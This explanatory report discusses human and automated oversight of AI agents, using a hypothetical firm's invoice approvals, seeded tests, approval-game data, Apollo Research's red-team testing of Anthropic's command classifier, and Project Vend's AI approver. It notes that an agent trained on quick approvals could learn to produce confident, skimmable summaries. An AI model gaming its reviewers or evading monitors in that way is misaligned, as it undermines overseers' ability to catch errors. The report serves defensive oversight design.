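The evidence for written reasons is weaker. IMDA suggests them for high-risk actions but reports no test of whether they change anyone's decision. The experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed suggest that written reasons could change decisions under the right conditions. Mitchell and colleagues propose a prompt such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This is better than "Reason for approval?" because the manager can't answer it with "OK", although she could learn a stock answer within a week.

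There is evidence of the problem that load limits are meant to solve, but not that they solve it. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but nobody gave them a break to see whether they recovered. In EU aviation security, screeners normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least ten. Northmoor could set a similar limit, but it would have to test its own approvers to find the right one for invoices.

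Rotation can prevent boredom, but it can also move someone away from suppliers she has spent years getting to know. Having approvers alternate between approving invoices and matching them by hand avoids part of that problem and also gives them practice. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted forms of the same task. Matching twenty invoices a month by hand, at eight minutes each, takes under three hours. The colonoscopy study gives a reason to think this practice is worthwhile, because the doctors' results fell within months, but the researchers didn't test whether regular unaided work would have prevented the fall.

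Separating roles also means checking the reviewer's targets. Mitchell and colleagues would remove output measures that discourage scrutiny. If the finance director judges the manager on how many suppliers she pays on time, every refusal counts against her, even though she gains nothing directly from an approval.

Training is a seventh option, and its content seems to matter. Pilots did no better after training about automation bias. The recruitment software company X0PA gives recruiters more specific training on the cases its agents tend to get wrong, such as candidates with unusual career paths. IMDA describes this training but doesn't say whether recruiters catch more errors as a result. Northmoor could similarly show its approvers the agent's last 30 real mistakes.

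Weak reviews can also make the agent worse. X0PA uses recruiters' overrides and feedback to refine its system. If Northmoor did the same with the manager's decisions, every wrong payment she approved would count as an example of good work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way could learn to produce whatever people approve quickly, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Northmoor should check a sample of approvals before using them for training.

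Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures but haven't tested any combination. They reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks someone to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't prove that people won't adapt. Northmoor can measure whether its own approvers adapt.

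### Warning signs in ordinary work

IMDA suggests three indicators that a company can track without testing anyone: how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate), how long they take to respond, and whether any reviewer's pattern of decisions differs sharply from everyone else's.

All three take little effort because the decision record already contains the data, but an unusual result on any of them can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a reviewer who stands out from the others may be the only one who reads the requests before deciding.

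Suppose one approver at Northmoor refuses 3% of requests and takes seven minutes over each, while the other refuses 0.4% and takes 50 seconds. If the second handles only repeat orders from large suppliers, the difference may simply reflect the requests they receive. Northmoor can rule that out by having the software assign requests to the two approvers at random. It should also allow for chance. At a refusal rate of 1%, 500 reviews produce about five refusals, so two refusals in a month with 500 reviews isn't alarming by itself.

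Mitchell and colleagues add some more revealing patterns, such as whether reviews take longer when the request is more complicated and whether the approver asks for more information when more is at stake. A manager who spends 50 seconds on a £4,200 repeat order and 50 seconds on a £90,000 order from a new supplier probably isn't reading either order.

They also point out that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers can turn data about oversight into data about performance. People will then adjust their behaviour to the measure. If Northmoor paid a bonus for refusing 3% of requests, its refusal rate would soon be 3%, but it would know no more about its wrong payments. The finance director should treat the indicators as a prompt to investigate, and use a seeded test to establish whether reviews work.

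### Seeded tests

A seeded test hides a known wrong request among the real ones. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than two decades, using a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and, after the screener responds, reveals that the picture was a test. This lets the airport measure how often its screeners find a threat, which it could not measure from real bombs.

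Northmoor could run its tests like this:

1. An internal auditor writes wrong requests based on past errors and known frauds, such as duplicate invoices, unlogged returns, inflated prices and orders dated after the invoice.
2. A second person confirms that each request really is wrong and that an approver could find the fault with the evidence and time she normally has.
3. The IT team marks the test requests in the payment system, where approvers can't see the mark, and makes the system refuse to pay them. It tries this out before the first test.
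4. The auditor arranges for calls about test requests to reach someone who knows about them, so that an approver who rings the warehouse gets the answer that would expose the fault.
5. The software releases the tests at random times, including the afternoon of the payment run.
6. A test counts as a catch only if the approver refuses or questions the request because of the actual fault.
7. As soon as she decides, the software tells her that it was a test and what was wrong.
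8. The auditor also counts how many correct requests she refused over the same period.

The last step stops someone from scoring well by refusing everything. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

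The game also illustrates why tests have to be rare. About 34% of its commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested. Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command each and didn't know what the study measured, caught 13.6%. The two groups saw different commands, so the gap has several possible causes. Rarity is a plausible one, because Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

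If Northmoor put 96 tests into one month's 1,000 requests, nearly a tenth of the queue would be wrong, and the manager would look harder than she normally does. Spreading them over four months, at 24 a month, lowers the share to about 2.4%. Even then, the results may overstate how well she normally catches errors, because real errors are rarer.

The number 96 comes from a standard formula for estimating a proportion. If q is the true catch rate, the number of tests needed to measure it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

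n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / 0.1²

The number of tests needed is largest when q is 50%, at 96. If the approver catches 80%, 62 tests are enough. Northmoor doesn't know q beforehand, so it should plan for 96.

Suppose its approvers catch 58 of the 96, or 60%. The true rate is then probably between 50% and 70%. Under the break-even rule, that puts the £4,000 threshold for established suppliers between about £3,400 and £4,800, which is precise enough for the finance director but not for comparing people or types of error. If two approvers share the tests equally, each one's rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way. If the tests cover four types of error, with 24 tests of each, the rate for each type is uncertain by 20 points either way.

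Northmoor should tell its approvers that the tests exist and what it will use them for. An approver with a true catch rate of 60% misses about four tests in ten, so disciplining her for a single miss would be unreasonable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Several misses in a row late in the day would be a good reason to try the break first.

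The tests cover only mistakes that somebody thought of. When a supplier's monthly statement or the daily reconciliation reveals a real error that an approver missed, the auditor should turn it into a new test.

### Results that should stop the process

A company should decide what a bad result means before it sees one, because afterwards everyone will have a reason to explain it away. Northmoor might set three rules.

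If its approvers catch 47 or fewer of the 96, the whole plausible range for their catch rate is below the 60% that the finance director assumed when he set the thresholds. He should then suspend the agent's authority to request payments above the threshold. Clerks would match those invoices by hand while he finds out whether the screen, the workload or the approvers' knowledge is causing the misses. The agent gets its authority back after he has made a change other than reminding approvers to be careful and has run a new set of tests.

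If anyone approves a false bank account in a test, changes to bank details should stop the same day. Northmoor gets only about 25 genuine changes a month, so it can plant perhaps one false change a month without making them common. Catching all twelve in a year would be reassuring, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. The company therefore can't rely on the test alone and must require a call to the contact on file for every change.

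If money leaves the bank because of a test, the block has failed. All tests and all the agent's payments should stop until the IT team knows why.

### The case for replacing approval

Some companies would respond to a poor result by removing the reviewer. They have four main substitutes. Hard limits make the harmful action impossible. Delayed execution leaves time for someone to object. Automated checks compare each action with rules or have another model judge it. With sampling, a person examines some of the actions afterwards.

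Speed is one argument for them. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and an agent that has to isolate a hacked computer can't wait eight minutes for an answer. The argument is weaker for Northmoor's invoices. Most of its suppliers give it 30 days to pay, so waiting until the next day for a review does little harm.

Cost is another. The claim that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of an agent's running costs has circulated widely this year. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites it, for example, in a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He attributes the figure to the consultancy McKinsey and correctly says that it concerns a customer-service agent in banking.

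The original figure, from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, covers only variable costs, which rise with each task, so it sounds broader when people repeat it without that detail. It leaves out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. Payments for the AI model make up another 20% to 25% of variable costs, a share McKinsey notes is significant for work such as writing code. McKinsey describes the figures as its own analysis but doesn't say how many banks they come from or how it calculated them.

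Even if the figure is right, oversight can be worth a large share of the total cost. Suppose the model costs Northmoor £4 for each invoice and the manager's review costs £12, so oversight is 75% of the total. For a £10,000 payment to an established supplier, a review that catches 60% of errors saves £30 on average, so dropping it would be a mistake. In McKinsey's own example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people provide oversight, and the cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person.

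The strongest argument is that automated checks may catch more. Anthropic says its classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including the experiment with dangerous commands. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, a Japanese trade-press article, describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI safety, tested the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work and told Anthropic which ones got through.

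Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic couldn't see. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It caught about half the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the rate at which the classifier would miss real attacks. Northmoor should use the same method for any automated check it buys, with some test cases that the vendor never sees.

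### What each substitute lets through

Hard limits aren't affected by fatigue, and they work at any speed. But Anthropic describes isolating an agent from the rest of a computer as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability. Limits also treat right and wrong actions of the same kind alike. The carton invoice exceeded the approval threshold but was within every other limit in the mandate.

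A delay can treat silence as approval. Northmoor could email each buyer a list of pending payments every morning and release those between £4,000 and £15,000 after 24 hours unless someone objects. This might work well because buyers know what they ordered, but they might not open the email. The auditor can test whether they check the list by adding wrong payments to it. If no buyer objects to them, the delay is postponing payments without catching errors.

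Sampling measures how often things go wrong, but it rarely catches a particular mistake. If a clerk checks 100 random payments a month and 0.5% of all payments are wrong, she has about a 39% chance of finding at least one wrong payment. If the agent deteriorates and 3% become wrong, the chance rises to 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a sudden decline, but most of the wrong payments will have reached someone's account by then.

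Failures in automated checks are harder to see. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors will together catch 99%. But two AI models may not be independent, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to test questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If Northmoor's invoice agent misreads a faint "1" as a "7", a checking model that reads the same scan may well make the same mistake.

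### An AI manager at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried having one model approve another's decisions in a very small but real business. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, set up with the company Andon Labs and run by an agent called Claudius. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

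Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic counts both as lost revenue. The leniency had partly shifted from discounts to refunds and credits, so a company that looked only at discounts would have judged the AI manager a success.

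The approving agent, Seymour Cash, also missed a legal problem that the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, had missed. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and neither agent objected. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Anthropic says Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the two ran on the same model.

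The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the AI manager. It gives more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and to tools that showed what each item had cost. These gave Claudius facts it didn't have, which a second copy of the model could not do. Claudius also had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase.

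This was not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones might make better decisions about what to refuse. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run shops and cafes. Still, the case shows that a company can't assume an AI approver works just because it sometimes says no. An AI approver needs the same seeded tests as a human one, using mistakes that the model it reviews actually makes.

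### What a company loses with the reviewer

Removing per-action approval also removes the person who can explain a particular decision. Pan argues that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, provided the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls. But a manager who signs 1,000 payments without reading them can't explain any of them, and is less accountable than a finance director who has chosen the automated checks, knows how many errors they miss and answers for the result.

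The loss of skill is a stronger objection. If nobody at Northmoor reviews invoices, then in five years nobody will be able to write good test cases or take over when the agent fails. Sampling and unaided practice can preserve some of that skill, but only if the company pays for the hours. A finance department that has just saved the cost of a full-time post may not want each remaining person to spend three hours a month matching invoices that the agent could match in seconds.

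Mitchell and colleagues also argue against relying on better-trained AI systems to make oversight unnecessary. They say this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety rules require oversight now. At Northmoor, an action should require a person's approval if she can get evidence that the agent and the automatic checks lack, and has time to do so. The call to the hinge maker meets both conditions.

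### Choosing a control

The table below applies this to actions where a mistake would matter. A volume is manageable if the approvers can give every request its full review time. The catch rate comes from seeded tests, and a company that hasn't run any should use the row for a low rate. The cut-offs of 60% and 90% are illustrative, and the higher one applies where the harm from a missed error can't be undone. If the law requires a person to decide, as it can for dismissals in California, a person still decides whichever row applies.

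| Can anyone undo the action? | Volume | Measured catch rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, quickly and fully | Any | Any | No approval; hard limits, automated checks and a random sample afterwards |
| Partly, or at a cost | Manageable | 60% or more | Approval above the break-even threshold; automated checks below it |
| Partly, or at a cost | Manageable | Under 60% | Lower limits for the agent and more automated checks; change the request or the workload, then test again |
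| Partly, or at a cost | Too high | 60% or more | Approval for the largest expected losses; automated checks and a tested delay for the rest |
| Partly, or at a cost | Too high | Under 60% | Automated checks and tight caps; no higher limit on the strength of a signature |
| No | Manageable | 90% or more | Approval with evidence from outside the agent, plus a cap on the possible loss |
| No | Manageable | Under 90% | Staff carry out the action, with a second person checking, until a new test succeeds |
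| No | Too high | Any | Forbid the agent to do it, or redesign the work so that mistakes are fewer or reversible |
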